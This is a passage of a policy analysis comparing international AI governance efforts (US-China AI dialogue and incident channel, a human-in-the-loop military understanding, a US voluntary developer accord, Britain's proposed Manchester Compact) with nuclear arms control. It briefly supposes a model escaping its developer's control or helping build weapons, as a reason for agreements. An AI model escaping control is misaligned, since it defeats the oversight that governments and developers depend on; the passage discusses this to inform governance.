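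Mahmood doubts that this would work, because arms control treaties have usually been between equals, or between a stronger side and a weaker one that had given up on catching up. The NPT is a partial exception, because in 1968 the United States had about three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. But each could already devastate the other, which mattered more than the ratio. Waiting for a bigger lead also resembles the American position in 1946, when officials overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Boudreaux and colleagues similarly conclude from the Baruch Plan that a rival will not accept an agreement that locks in the other side's advantage.

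AI may also make countries vulnerable in a way that does not depend on who is ahead. A model that escapes its developer's control, or that helps someone make a weapon, could harm the country that built it as easily as any other. If both governments came to believe this, they would have a reason to reach an agreement even if one were ahead in AI. Boudreaux and colleagues expect no broad agreement until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

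Offering to share AI technology has become a weaker incentive for countries to join an agreement. Under the NPT, countries that gave up the bomb could get reactors they would have struggled to build alone. Most countries still need help to get advanced chips, but anyone can download a good model. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China has been courting other countries with open models. A country that can get a capable model for free has little reason to accept inspections in return for one.

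### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails earlier in 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Officials held the first round of a dialogue on AI just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The two governments then agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both agreements from the Chinese side.

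The channel can be compared to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Nuclear powers can at least start from a shared idea of an emergency, such as a missile launch, while AI has no such obvious trigger.

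Chinese participants seem to have seen the same problem. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What the November AI dialogue will discuss") that China and the United States should agree on what counts as a major risk and give more countries a say. They should also decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what the consequences should be for failing to report them. Xinhua reported in September that China's foreign ministry also wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance.

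Bessent described a similar agenda before the leaders met again in Shenzhen. The dialogue would let the two sides share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods may be difficult. In a study of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China, which Hatz reviews, Jeffrey Ding found that the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing its secrets. A test for dangerous AI abilities could likewise reveal what the tester's own models can do.

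The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced one understanding about weapons. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. This appears to go beyond a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work. Without that explanation, a commander who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds might count as involved.

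Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. This need not prevent an agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union also competed while they negotiated arms control. But the United States is already restricting chip access, its main source of leverage, to slow China down, and has not offered that access in exchange for limits on AI.

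So far the two governments have made no agreement about what private developers may build. The law professor Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, thinks the governments should next address what developers must do before releasing a system.

The United States has a separate accord with its own developers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed it on 29 September and that it provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres at the same time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

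### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to bring in more countries. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

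- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

A government could write the second and third into law and enforce them. The first is partly an unsolved research problem, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable model will do what people want. The announcement includes no ban, international inspectors or penalties. Unless negotiators add some, the Compact would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention than to the NPT.

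Britain is offering other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Smaller governments that cannot test models themselves might value the institute's help, as some countries value the IAEA's technical assistance.

Burnham wants an international agreement before Britain passes its own dedicated AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order avoids subjecting British companies to rules that their competitors don't face. It also means that Britain will be asking other governments to regulate their developers in ways that it does not yet regulate British ones.

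Burnham will have to win over a sceptical United States and an ambitious China, resist pressure from technology companies, and work to a tight timetable, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) (roughly, "A 'coalition of the willing' for AI"), a Greek report that draws on Politico. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the Miami summit, where they also have to settle tariffs.
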